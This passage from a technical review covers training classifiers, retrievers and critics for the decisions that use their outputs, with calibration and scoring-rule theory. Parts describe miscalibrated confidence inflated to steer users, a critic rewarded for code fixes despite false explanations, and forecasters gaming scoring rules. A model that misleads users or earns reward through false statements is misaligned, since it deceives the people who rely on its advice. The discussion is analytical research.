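Realised utility fell on all four real datasets, and a small neural network gave the same result. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to a general mismatch between training losses and final measures of performance, but their formula also has a more specific problem. Suppose the classifier is right on 80% of a group of cases and states a confidence of 80%. Accepting its advice earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. The formula instead gives 0.6 when the label is right and −0.6 when it is wrong, for an average of only 0.36. That is less than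 the 0.5 the person earns by solving the task, so the training loss treats useful, well-calibrated advice as harmful.

Training can raise the score by exaggerating the classifier's confidence, since stating 100% brings the average up to 0.6. It can also lower the confidence below 75%, so that the person makes the decision alone. On the FICO data, the retrained classifier was always uncertain, so the team's realised utility fell from 0.575 with the original classifier to 0.5, which is what people achieve alone.

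Bansal and colleagues cut each dataset to two inputs and searched exhaustively for the classifier with the highest realised utility. They found classifiers that were clearly better for the team on the artificial data, but on fresh cases from the real datasets the gains were at most 0.007.

### When people follow a different rule

Real people don't necessarily compare a stated confidence with a calculated threshold. Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, assumed that people take advice when they are unsure of their own answer. If a person's confidence in their own answer is *C*, and *F*(*C*) is the chance that the confidence they need to ignore advice is below *C*, the best weight for that training example is

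*w* = 1 − *F*(*C*)

Each image's weight is the probability that the person will follow the classifier's advice, which they do when their own confidence is below a threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, an image that people are 90% sure about gets a weight of 0.1, and one they are 60% sure about gets 0.4. The classifier then trains on ordinary prediction loss with these weights, so the training loss has no flat regions.

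Mahmood and colleagues tested two classifiers on 130 people, who each labelled 18 photographs of everyday objects or dog breeds. The researchers estimated people's confidence from how often participants in an earlier study agreed about an image. The figures for people working alone also came from that study.

| Images | People alone | Standard classifier | Weighted classifier | People with standard | People with weighted |
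|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The weighted classifier was less accurate overall, but people did better with it because they mostly ignored its mistakes on objects and benefited from its better advice on dogs. The researchers had stopped training both classifiers early, at about human accuracy, because full training would have made them extremely accurate. The trial therefore supports this kind of training for classifiers that have to trade one kind of accuracy for another.

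The gain could disappear if obvious mistakes make people distrust the classifier. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) assumes that people follow their own judgement when they are confident, and that each disagreement in those cases makes them less likely to take the classifier's advice when they are unsure. Under this assumption, if the classifier disagrees with them on 40% of the cases where they are confident, they follow it on 60% of the cases where they are unsure.

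Suppose people are right on half of the cases they are unsure about, and ignore a classifier's advice on these cases as often as it disagrees with them on cases they are confident about. With a classifier that is right on 70% of the unsure cases but disagrees on 40% of the confident ones, the team gets 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62% of the unsure cases right. With a classifier that is right on only 65% but disagrees on 10%, the team gets 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 50% = 63.5% right.

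Amin and colleagues simulated this rule on the same set of photographs. The person and classifier together were right 69.1% of the time with a standard classifier and 70.0% with one trained for the cases people find hard, so most of the advantage seen in the trial disappeared. Training on the new rule gave 70.9%. Switching between two classifiers, one trained to agree with confident people and one to help unsure people, gave 75.1%. Part of that gain may come from having a second network, since the two classifiers were 82.6% accurate without any person, compared with 69.9% for the standard classifier.

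The classifier trained to agree is also an example of steering. People ignore its advice when they are confident, so its advice on those decisions can only make them trust later advice. If they are confidently wrong, the classifier confirms their mistake.

### Exaggerated confidence

Engineers can also leave the labels alone and change only the stated confidence. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) recorded how people revised their answers after seeing advice, and found that they changed them only about half the time. The researchers trained one small network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and another to predict by how much, then used both to find the stated confidence that would lead to the best final answers.

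The resulting formula made the advice sound more certain. Adding 1 to the log-odds, for example, turns a confidence of 60% into 80%. In new trials with 50 people per task, the exaggerated advice generally improved final answers. British participants' accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points in identifying art periods and 1.7 points in identifying cities. Across the American and British trials, the improvement in accuracy had a p-value of 0.009.

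The advice in these tasks was usually more accurate than the participants, so getting participants to rely on it more was likely to help. Participants also got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) found that participants who saw the classifier's confidence were more likely to follow wrong advice when that confidence was too high.

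### One score and two doctors

A classifier trained for one person's decisions can also fail another person who uses it. Suppose an untreated disease carries a loss of 10. A family doctor can prevent it with a cream that carries a loss of 1, and a surgeon can do so with an operation that carries a loss of 5. The family doctor should treat any patient whose risk is above 1/10 (10%), and the surgeon should operate on any patient whose risk is above 5/10 (50%).

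A clinic has equal numbers of patients with low, medium and high risk, and trains a score on the family doctor's decisions:

| Patients | True risk | Score | Family doctor | Surgeon using the score | Surgeon's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 2% | 5% | Doesn't treat | Doesn't operate | Don't operate |
| Medium risk | 20% | 60% | Treats | Operates | Don't operate |
| High risk | 80% | 60% | Treats | Operates | Operate |

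The score is perfect for the family doctor. With it, the surgeon's average loss is 3.4 per patient, the same as if the surgeon never operated. Choosing a different threshold doesn't help, because medium-risk and high-risk patients get the same score. If the surgeon knew the true risks, the average loss would be 2.4.

The same problem arises when one person's costs change. If the cream becomes three times as expensive, the family doctor should stop treating medium-risk patients, but can't identify them from the score. A calibrated probability for each of the three groups would work for both doctors before and after the price change, without retraining.

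Calibration alone doesn't make a score this detailed. Half of the patients who score 60% get the disease, so the clinic could calibrate the score by changing 60% to 50% and 5% to 2%. The surgeon would then know the real odds but still couldn't tell medium-risk patients from high-risk ones.

### Decision calibration

Full calibration is much harder when there are many possible outcomes. A classifier for seven skin conditions gives seven probabilities, and full calibration requires each condition to occur as often as predicted among all images given the same seven probabilities. Even with every probability rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 8,008 possible predictions to check.

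Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, check only the differences that could change a decision. Write *p̂*(*X*) for the predicted probabilities, δ for a rule that picks an action from them and ℓ for a person's losses. A classifier is decision calibrated for a set of losses if

average of ℓ(*Ŷ*, δ(*p̂*(*X*))) = average of ℓ(*Y*, δ(*p̂*(*X*)))

where *Ŷ* is an outcome drawn from the predicted probabilities and *Y* is the real outcome. This must hold for every loss in the set and every rule that would be best for one of those losses if the predictions were correct.

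The condition guarantees that people whose losses are in the set can calculate their average loss in advance, and that they can't do better by borrowing a rule designed for someone else's losses. For the two doctors, it roughly means that the average predicted risk must match the actual disease rate both among the patients each doctor would treat and among those each would not treat.

If people choose among *K* actions, their decisions divide the possible predictions into *K* regions with straight boundaries. Zhao and colleagues correct a trained classifier on held-out data as follows:

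1. Search for the division into *K* regions with the largest total gap between predicted and observed frequencies.
2. In each region, calculate the average difference between what happened and what the classifier predicted.
3. Add that difference to every prediction in the region, and adjust the results so that they are still valid probabilities.
4. Repeat until the largest gap is below a chosen tolerance ε.

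Each correction also reduces squared error. In the clinic, two-thirds of the patients have scores 10 points too high, so correcting them lowers the average squared error by ⅔ × 0.1², or about 0.007. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process ends after at most about *K*/ε² rounds.

Searching every possible division takes too much computation, so in practice Zhao and colleagues smooth the boundaries and search by gradient descent. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient in general, even though it needs relatively little data.

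Zhao and colleagues tested the method on HAM10000, a dataset of skin-lesion images, with a classifier that was about 90% accurate. In one example, a hospital chose whether to treat patients. The hospital's actual losses were generally much larger than the classifier's probabilities implied, and recalibration nearly eliminated this gap. The researchers also generated 500 random loss functions with three actions each. About five rounds of correction reduced both the average and the worst gap more than Dirichlet calibration, an existing method, did. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, and the decisions improved only slightly.

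The experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday things, used 40,000 images for correction and 10,000 for testing, and varied the number of classes from 10 to 1,000. With 1,000 classes, the gap still shrank, but by less and with more overfitting, while Dirichlet calibration did much worse. In both experiments, the main benefit was that people could predict their losses. This is useful to a hospital that may never learn what happened to some of its patients, but it doesn't necessarily improve their treatment.

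### Omniprediction

A classifier that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that must also let users calculate decisions about as good as those of the best rule in some benchmark class. This must hold for any loss in a large family, so users can choose the loss after training.

*Omnipredictors* (2021) obtains this from multicalibration, which requires that, within each of many overlapping groups of patients, predictions be right on average among those who receive the same prediction. Suppose a blood test separates the clinic's medium-risk patients from its high-risk ones. The calibrated score of 50% fails this requirement, because 80% of the patients with one test result get the disease and only 20% of those with the other do. Correcting the score separates the two groups, and the surgeon can then use it.

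The general argument compares the predictor with a benchmark rule that sets each patient's dose of a drug. Among patients with the same predicted risk, multicalibration ensures that the rule gives nearly the same average dose to those who will get the disease as to those who won't. If the loss is convex, giving everyone in the group the average dose instead can't increase the expected loss by much. One dose for the whole group is therefore about as good as the rule, and the doctor can calculate the best single dose from the predicted risk.

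Multicalibration needs a lot of data. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes an approach that needs less data. It combines ordinary calibration with multiaccuracy, which requires predictions to be right on average in each group but not separately at each predicted value. According to *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023), this combination works for non-convex losses too. These guarantees assume that decisions don't change the risks being predicted.

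### What calibration costs

For yes-or-no outcomes, it is fairly easy to produce probabilities that every user can rely on. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) measures calibration by swap regret. This is how much a person could gain by consistently replacing one response with another, for example by operating whenever the score is 40%. Predictions are perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who relies only on them has any swap regret. The calibration decision loss is the largest swap regret over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

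*Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) summarises what is possible when a forecaster predicts outcomes one at a time and they can follow any pattern. For yes-or-no outcomes, a 2024 method by Hu and Wu keeps every user's total swap regret after *T* predictions to roughly √*T*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 0.01 per decision after 10,000 predictions. With many possible outcomes, the number of predictions needed for full calibration to within ε can grow exponentially as ε shrinks.

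Guaranteeing low regret instead of full calibration only partly avoids this difficulty. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) shows that a much better guarantee for users with any number of actions would also solve a long-standing problem in calibration. Limiting the number of actions helps, as in Zhao and colleagues' method, but more classes still require more data. Under their bound, checking 1,000 classes as precisely as seven takes about 20,000 times as many examples.

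### When users have their own information

Most of these guarantees cover people who decide from the prediction alone. A doctor, for example, has also examined the patient, and this can make a calibrated probability hard to use well. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that a rational person may need the classifier's confidence to be aligned with their own. Roughly, this means that an outcome should be more likely when both the person and the classifier are more confident in it.

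Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this in a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, then saw an AI's probability and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three groups. In one of these, the game made players' own impressions misleading by choosing the visible cards so that they tended to see fewer red cards when the pile had more red than the AI's probability implied.

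When players' first guess was wrong, they switched to the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often in the two well-aligned groups than in the misaligned one. But the well-aligned groups also saw different cards from the misaligned group, which may explain part of the difference. A fourth group saw cards chosen in the same misleading way as the misaligned group's, but the researchers had used multicalibration to correct the AI's probabilities for players' confidence. The correction raised the share of best guesses by only about 2 percentage points, and the evidence for an improvement was weak among players whose first guess was wrong.

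Alignment may matter more as people gain experience. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment lets a learner more efficiently find the best way to combine the two confidences. In data from two studies with people, a learner that assumed alignment could still reduce regret when alignment was only approximate.

### When one known decision is enough

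Training for a single decision still has an advantage when the model is too simple to suit every decision maker. Suppose the clinic wants a printed chart with only two risk levels. Minimising squared error groups low- and medium-risk patients at 11% and leaves high-risk patients at 80%. Both numbers are calibrated, and the surgeon makes the best decisions with them. The family doctor, however, treats everyone, because even 11% is above the 10% threshold for treatment, and the average loss is 1 per patient. A chart trained to minimise the family doctor's loss would group medium-risk patients with high-risk ones and reduce the average to 0.73.

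No two-level chart can serve both doctors, so a clinic with only a family doctor should train for that doctor's decisions. A clinic that can use three levels can serve both doctors with one chart. Zhao and colleagues show that engineers can also use one decision-calibrated classifier to derive a simpler score for each user that has at most one value per action and leaves that user's decisions unchanged. If a user's loss function changes, the engineers can derive a new score from the same classifier.

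How a classifier should be trained for a team also depends on the people in it. In Bansal and colleagues' model, if a task becomes easier and the cost of solving it falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the person's threshold rises from 75% to 90%. A classifier trained to be reliable above 75% may then need retraining, even though the patients or borrowers have not changed.

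## Retrievers and critics inside language-model systems

A component's output can also go to a language model instead of a person. In many systems, a retriever chooses documents for the language model to read before it answers a question. In some, a second model acts as a critic, commenting on the first model's draft so that the first model can revise it.

Engineers can train retrievers and critics on a local loss. The retriever learns to find documents that people have labeled as relevant to a question, and the critic learns to find errors that people have marked in a draft. Engineers can instead train the retriever on whether its documents improve the final answer, and the critic on whether the revised draft is better.

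### Documents that help a language model

Documents that are relevant to a question don't always help answer it. For example, one test question asks what the Vermont Catamounts men's soccer team's current conference was called from 1988 to 1996. A search for the team finds articles about Vermont's football, basketball and ice hockey teams, none of which contains the answer. The answer is in a passage about the America East Conference that doesn't mention Vermont. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) adds that a language model may fail to use a passage that people find relevant, and may benefit from one that a relevance search ranks low.

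Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, trained a retriever on how much each document helped a language model predict the right text. The retriever gives each document *d* a similarity *s*(*d*) to the input. For the 20 most similar documents, training converts these similarities into shares that add up to 1:

*P*(*d*) = exp(*s*(*d*)/γ) / Σ exp(*s*(*d*′)/γ)

A frozen language model, whose parameters stay fixed, then reads the input with each document in turn. Write *p*(*d*) for the probability it gives to the correct continuation. These probabilities produce a second set of shares:

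*Q*(*d*) = exp(*p*(*d*)/β) / Σ exp(*p*(*d*′)/β)

The loss is Σ *P*(*d*) log(*P*(*d*)/*Q*(*d*)), which is zero when the two sets match. Shi and colleagues set both γ and β to 0.1.

Suppose the language model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 with document A and 0.3 with document B, but the retriever gives A a similarity of 0.6 and B 0.7. The language model's shares are 88% for A and 12% for B, while the retriever's are 27% and 73%. The loss is about 1.0, and training reduces it by raising A's similarity and lowering B's. Picking the top documents is a step function, like picking a route, but the shares change smoothly, so they have a usable slope.

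The training scores came from one version of GPT-3, but the retriever also helped other models. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, the original retriever improved text prediction by an average of 4.7% and the trained one by 7.7%. On question answering with Codex, another OpenAI model, most of the benefit came from having a retriever at all:

| Test | No retriever | Original retriever | Trained retriever |
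|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.3 | 71.4 | 71.8 |
| Natural Questions | 40.6 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| TriviaQA | 73.6 | 76.8 | 77.3 |

Later work uses the same idea. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes Revela, a 2025 retriever trained on a language-modelling objective without labelled pairs of questions and documents.

### Training several components on one answer

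Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three components together. A rewriter splits the question into simpler search questions, a selector picks useful documents from the ten that a retriever finds, and a generator writes the answer. The same 8-billion-parameter language model plays all three roles with different prompts. The retriever stays fixed, so the selector learns which documents to pass on.

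Each component first learns its task from examples. Reinforcement learning then trains all three on the same reward, the F1 score of the final answer, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Small penalties discourage faults such as asking more than four search questions or listing the same document twice.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three components, examples only | 44.7 | 43.0 | 46.7 |
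| All three, then trained on answers | 48.3 | 46.4 | 48.6 |
| No selector, trained on answers | 47.9 | 46.2 | 47.5 |
| No rewriter, trained on answers | 47.1 | 45.3 | 47.2 |
| Best competing method | 46.5 | 44.5 | 45.9 |

Training on answers added 2 to 4 points, but the selector contributed little on the first two datasets. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues left one component at a time out of the joint training. Every omission lowered performance, with the smallest drop when they omitted the selector. They suggest that the generator had learned to ignore unhelpful documents by itself.

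A better retriever made a larger difference. When Chen and colleagues replaced the original retriever with BGE, without retraining the other components, the jointly trained system's HotpotQA score rose from 48.3 to 56.5, and its lead over the best competing method shrank from 1.8 points to 0.7. An engineer with a weak retriever should therefore probably replace it before training the other components on answers.

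### A critic trained on revisions

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic called CTRL to comment on programs. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of correct or incorrect. A separate drafting model then revises the program. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to grade the critique itself.

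The critic and the drafter both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model, and only the critic changed. Training used 18,820 programming problems and had two stages:

1. A model writes critiques with the help of test results. If a draft fails some tests, the model sees the input, the expected output and the actual output. If it fails all of them, the model receives a hint to recommend a fresh start. The critic then learns to write the same critiques without seeing the results.
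2. The critic writes eight critiques of the same draft, and the drafter makes a revision from each. Training favours critiques whose revisions did better than the group's average.

For example, if two of the eight revisions pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful critiques get a training weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.7, and the others get −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the draft contributes nothing to this part of the training.

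*RL4F* (2023) used the same two stages earlier, training a critic first on written critiques and then on the results of a fixed GPT-3 model's revisions.

A critic can do harm, because the drafter may break a program that already works. After the first stage, critiques raised the pass rate on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, only from 7.9% to 8.4%, because they fixed 3.5% of programs but broke 3.0%. After the second stage, they fixed 4.7% and broke 0.9%, for a pass rate of 11.8%. An untrained critic that could see the test results did equally well.

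Xie and colleagues also used the trained critic with GPT-4o as the drafter. The table shows pass rates after one revision.

| Drafter | Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 7.9% | 30.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen | Untrained Qwen | 8.4% | 32.1% | 77.8% |
| Qwen | GPT-4o | 10.7% | 32.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen | CTRL | 11.8% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | None | 20.6% | 32.3% | 77.7% |
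| GPT-4o | Untrained Qwen | 20.2% | 35.4% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 21.0% | 34.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | CTRL | 23.0% | 33.4% | 77.8% |

The critiques also helped the stronger drafter, GPT-4o, on CodeContests, where five rounds raised its pass rate to 25.5%. On LiveCodeBench, though, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic than with CTRL. Training a critic on one drafter's revisions therefore doesn't guarantee better critiques for another drafter.

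### Sharing credit for one score

When several components share a final score, it is hard to tell which of them was responsible for it. Suppose the generator answers correctly 60% of the time with a good document and 20% of the time with a bad one, because it can sometimes answer from memory. A retriever that picks the good document still gets no reward in four runs out of ten. An engineer needs about 10 runs with each document for the difference in average reward to reach twice its standard error. If a later component then spoils half of the correct answers, the success rates fall to 30% and 10%, and the engineer needs about 30 runs with each document.

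Chen and colleagues reduced this noise with a second network that estimates the expected reward, so each component learns from the difference between the actual reward and the estimate. Xie and colleagues found such estimates unstable for critiques, whose value depends on the whole text, so they compared critiques of the same draft instead.

In *Agentic-R*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison for a retriever that serves a search agent, a language model that searches several times before answering. They stop the agent at one search and, separately for each of 20 candidate passages, give it the passage and let it continue to a final answer. Everything before that search is identical, so differences in the answers are better evidence of how useful each passage is.

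This takes a lot of computation if every search needs its own comparison. With eight attempts at a question, three searches per attempt and four alternative results at each search, the system would need 8 × 4³ = 512 complete attempts. *CoSearch* (Zeng, Collins and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing similar searches from attempts the agent has already made. It trains a ranker, which reorders the retriever's results, together with the agent. The ranker gets an immediate reward for placing a document that contains the correct answer near the top. If it does this well enough, its reward also includes the F1 score of the final answer.

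Joint training gave an average F1 score of 0.568 over seven question sets, compared with 0.553 for a fixed ranker. Moving every document that contained the correct answer to the top gave 0.626, so joint training closed about a fifth of the gap between the fixed ranker and that score. *RICE-PO* (2026) also uses immediate feedback. It tries alternatives to uncertain search queries and scores them by what they retrieve, because a final reward can credit reasoning steps that had no effect on the search.

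### Training while the other components change

A component's best output also depends on what the other components do with it. If a generator often misses facts in the middle of long documents, the selector should prefer short ones. This preference becomes a mistake once the generator learns to read long documents properly. World models had a similar problem when their value estimates changed.

Freezing the other components, as in REPLUG and CTRL, avoids the problem during training, but the trained component may work well only with those components. Liu and colleagues instead alternate between training the search agent with the retriever frozen and training the retriever on the improved agent's searches. Each round has a stable target but makes the previous round's training slightly out of date.

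### Local rewards that agree with the final result

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, address both difficulties by learning a separate reward for each component. Write *r*ₖ(*x*, *y*) for the reward that component *k* gets for output *y* on input *x*, and *R* for the score of the whole system. The local reward is aligned if, for any two outputs *y*⁺ and *y*⁻,

*r*ₖ(*x*, *y*⁺) ≥ *r*ₖ(*x*, *y*⁻) implies E[*R* | *y*⁺] ≥ E[*R* | *y*⁻]

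With everything else fixed, an output with a higher local reward must lead to a system result that is at least as good, averaged over the behaviour of the later components.

To learn the reward, Wu and colleagues run the system up to component *k*, sample two outputs and run the rest of the system from each. They then fit *r*ₖ to prefer the output with the better average result, using the same kind of loss as for reward models trained on human comparisons. After this initial fitting, Optimas repeats four steps:

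1. Pick a component at random.
2. Change it to increase its local reward. The change can be a new prompt, a different setting, a choice of language model or an update to the component's parameters.
3. Run the whole system on a small validation set and keep the change only if the overall score improves.
4. After a successful change, collect new pairs of outputs and update the local rewards.

The second step needs no runs of the whole system, which saves computation. The fourth keeps the local rewards from going out of date.

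Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems. The last column shows how often the local rewards ranked two outputs in the same order as the overall results.

| Task | Before | Best other method | Optimas | Test cases | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 99 | 85% |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 500 | 65% |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 | 96 | 77% |
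| HotpotQA | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 100 | 72% |
| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 | 70 | 91% |

Optimas scored highest on every task, but some of the gains are too small to be reliable. On product recommendation, it was right about three more users out of 99 than the original system. Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 11.9% over the best alternative, but on two tasks they didn't use the highest competing score. The average is 10.6% when Optimas is compared with the best alternative on every task, counting the original system as an alternative.

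The local rewards ranked 78% of pairs correctly on average, so they met the alignment condition only approximately. A GPT-4o judge that saw 20 examples ranked 50% correctly, no better than guessing. When Wu and colleagues trained the same component with local rewards of different accuracy, more accurate rewards generally led to better results. Across the five tasks, however, accuracy didn't predict the size of the gain. The code-writing system had the most accurate local rewards but one of the smallest improvements.

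Even perfectly aligned rewards might not lead to the best system. Wu and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that Optimas reaches a point where changing any one component can't improve the system. If an improvement requires two components to switch to a new format together, each change alone could lower the score, and Optimas would reject both. Results can also vary with minor settings. In one HotpotQA experiment, trying 3, 5, 7 or 10 candidate prompts at each step gave F1 scores of 28, 19, 30 and 24.

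The local rewards also reproduce biases in the overall measure. In one system, the learned reward was higher for short outputs, and the improved prompt explicitly limited their length. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the F1 score, which falls from 1 to 0.67 if a correct three-word answer has three extra words. Short outputs are useful for a benchmark but may not be for a reader who wants an explanation.

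### Whether the documents are still evidence

People often use the retrieved documents to check an answer, but a system can be rewarded for a correct answer that its documents don't support. In the Vermont example, Chen and colleagues' trained system selected only the passage about the America East Conference and correctly answered "North Atlantic Conference". That passage gives the conference's old name but doesn't show that Vermont plays in it, so a reader couldn't verify the answer from that passage alone. The selector left out another retrieved document, which stated that most Vermont teams play in that conference.

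Before training on answers, the same system had selected eight documents and answered wrongly, so the trained selection was still an improvement. One example can't show how often evidence goes missing. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues measured how relevant the selected documents were or how often they supported the answer. Shi and colleagues did find that random documents made predictions worse, so their gains required suitable text. They also acknowledge that it is unclear when the language model relies on a document and when on its own memory.

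The generator's memory can also distort training, because a generator that has memorized an answer may answer correctly whatever the retriever finds, and useless documents then receive the full reward. Liu and colleagues address this by combining the two kinds of training. They count a passage as a good example only if it leads to a correct answer and a large language model scores its relevance to the search at 60 or more out of 100. When several passages lead to correct answers, they choose the most relevant one.

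Zeng and colleagues' immediate reward is a weaker safeguard because it depends only on whether a document contains the correct answer. If the answer is the North Atlantic Conference, an article that only mentions it in a list of sports leagues could count as relevant. When none of the candidate documents contains the answer, the ranker's reward depends on the final answer alone, so the ranker can earn credit for documents the agent didn't need.

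### Whether the critiques are still true

Xie and colleagues did measure the accuracy of CTRL's verdicts, using a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising passing and failing programs. The untrained critic scored 61.2. The first training stage raised this to 68.6 and the second to 69.1. Training on revisions made the critiques much more useful but barely changed the accuracy of the verdicts. On JudgeBench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers on a range of subjects, the critic was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

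They didn't measure whether the individual statements in the critiques were true, and one of their published examples includes a false statement. The task was to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most *k* 0s or at most *k* 1s. The draft program counted the substrings that met each condition separately and added the totals, so it counted some substrings twice. For the string 01 with *k* = 1, it returned 6 instead of 3. The critique correctly judged the program wrong and mentioned the overlap, but it also falsely stated that the program considered only runs of 0s and 1s instead of every substring.

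The critique then recommended checking every substring, which would give the right count but more slowly than the original method with the duplicates removed. If the revised program passed its tests, the false statement would earn as much reward as an accurate explanation of the double counting.

Two other measurements suggest that CTRL often prompts a rewrite instead of a precise repair. The average similarity between drafts and revisions was 0.31 with CTRL and 0.48 when the untrained model criticised its own work. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of programs revised with CTRL exceeded the time limit, compared with 10.5% of the original drafts. A rewrite can succeed even if the critique misidentifies the fault. That is enough for an automatic system, but the critique could mislead a programmer who reads it to understand a bug.

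*Critique-RL* (2025) trains critics both to judge answers correctly and to give helpful feedback, arguing that earlier reinforcement learning methods neglected the combination. This directly rewards correct verdicts, but a critic can still give a false explanation for a correct verdict. To train for true explanations, engineers would also need to check the critic's statements, for example by having people verify a sample of them against the draft.

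## Forecasters rewarded for the outcomes of their advice

The critic in the previous section could earn its full reward with a false statement because the reward depended only on the revised program. Economists have long studied a simpler version of this problem, in which an expert makes a forecast, a decision maker (the principal) acts on it, and the principal pays the expert according to what happens. The expert can be a consultant or a trained model that receives a reward instead of payment.

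### Proper scoring rules

When a forecast affects nothing, the principal can pay for honesty with a proper scoring rule. This is a formula for scoring a forecast against the outcome, under which experts can't expect to do better than by reporting the probabilities they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. One strictly proper rule is the quadratic score, which for a yes-or-no event is

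score = 1 − 2(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the expert believes the probability is *q*, the expected score is

1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*) − 2(*p* − *q*)²

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when *p* = *q*. An expert who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects 0.58 from reporting 70% and 0.50 from reporting 90%.

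Ordinary accuracy training also uses proper scoring rules. Minimising squared error is the same as maximising the quadratic score, and the usual training loss for language models is the negative of the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. Wu (2025), a doctoral thesis, treats proper scoring rules as incentives for the components of AI systems.

The middle term, 2*q*(1 − *q*), is a penalty for uncertainty. It is largest when the event has a 50% chance and zero when the outcome is certain. An expert who can't influence the event can't change this penalty, but a forecast can reduce it by changing which event the principal scores or how likely the event is.

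### Forecasts that choose the action

Suppose a company can launch product A, which has a 60% chance of success, or product B, which has a 10% chance. Success is worth 10 and failure is worth nothing. An expert who knows these chances forecasts both, and the company launches the product with the higher forecast. The expert then receives the quadratic score for that product's forecast.

Honest forecasts lead the company to launch A and give the expert an expected score of 0.52. If the expert instead reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the company launches B. The forecast for B is accurate and B's failure is easy to predict, so the expected score rises to 0.82. Nobody discovers the false forecast for A, because A never reaches the market. According to *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011), the problem arises because the principal can check only the forecast for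 the chosen action.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that the problem extends beyond the quadratic score. According to Hudson's summary of their result in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), if a principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats success and failure alike) can guarantee both that the principal chooses the right action and that the forecast for that action is honest.

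### Paying in shares

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) work out which ways of paying an expert lead to the right decision. In their model, the expert recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and the principal follows the recommendation. A payment rule is proper if recommending the best action and forecasting honestly maximizes the expert's expected payment.

Their first theorem is that a proper rule can elicit only one fact about the recommended action's outcome, its expected utility to the principal. Suppose two actions are equally good for the principal, but an honest expert earns more from the first, perhaps because its outcome is easier to predict. If the first action became slightly worse for the principal, the expert would still earn more from it and would recommend it over the better action. A proper rule must therefore pay an honest expert equally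 for actions with equal expected utility, so it cannot add a bonus for correctly forecasting the spread of outcomes.

They then prove that every proper rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project, where each share pays 1 per unit of utility. A fixed number of free shares is enough to reward the best recommendation. To elicit the expected utility as well, the principal can sell shares at a rising price. Suppose the price starts at zero and rises by 1 for each share bought. An expert who expects a share to pay 6 buys until the price reaches 6, which reveals the estimate. If the expert reports an expected utility of *m* and the project produces *u*, the payment is

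*m*·*u* − *m*²/2

The first term is the payout from *m* shares, and the second is their total price. When the true expected utility is μ, an honest report earns the expert μ²/2 on average, so the expert also gains by recommending the action with the highest μ.

The table compares this payment with the quadratic score in the product example, where *m* is ten times the forecast for the launched product.

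| Forecasts for A and B | Product launched | Expected quadratic score | Expected payment from shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 10% (honest) | A | 0.52 | 18 |
| 5% and 10% | B | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 90% and 10% | A | 0.34 | 13.5 |
| 60% and 50% | A | 0.52 | 18 |

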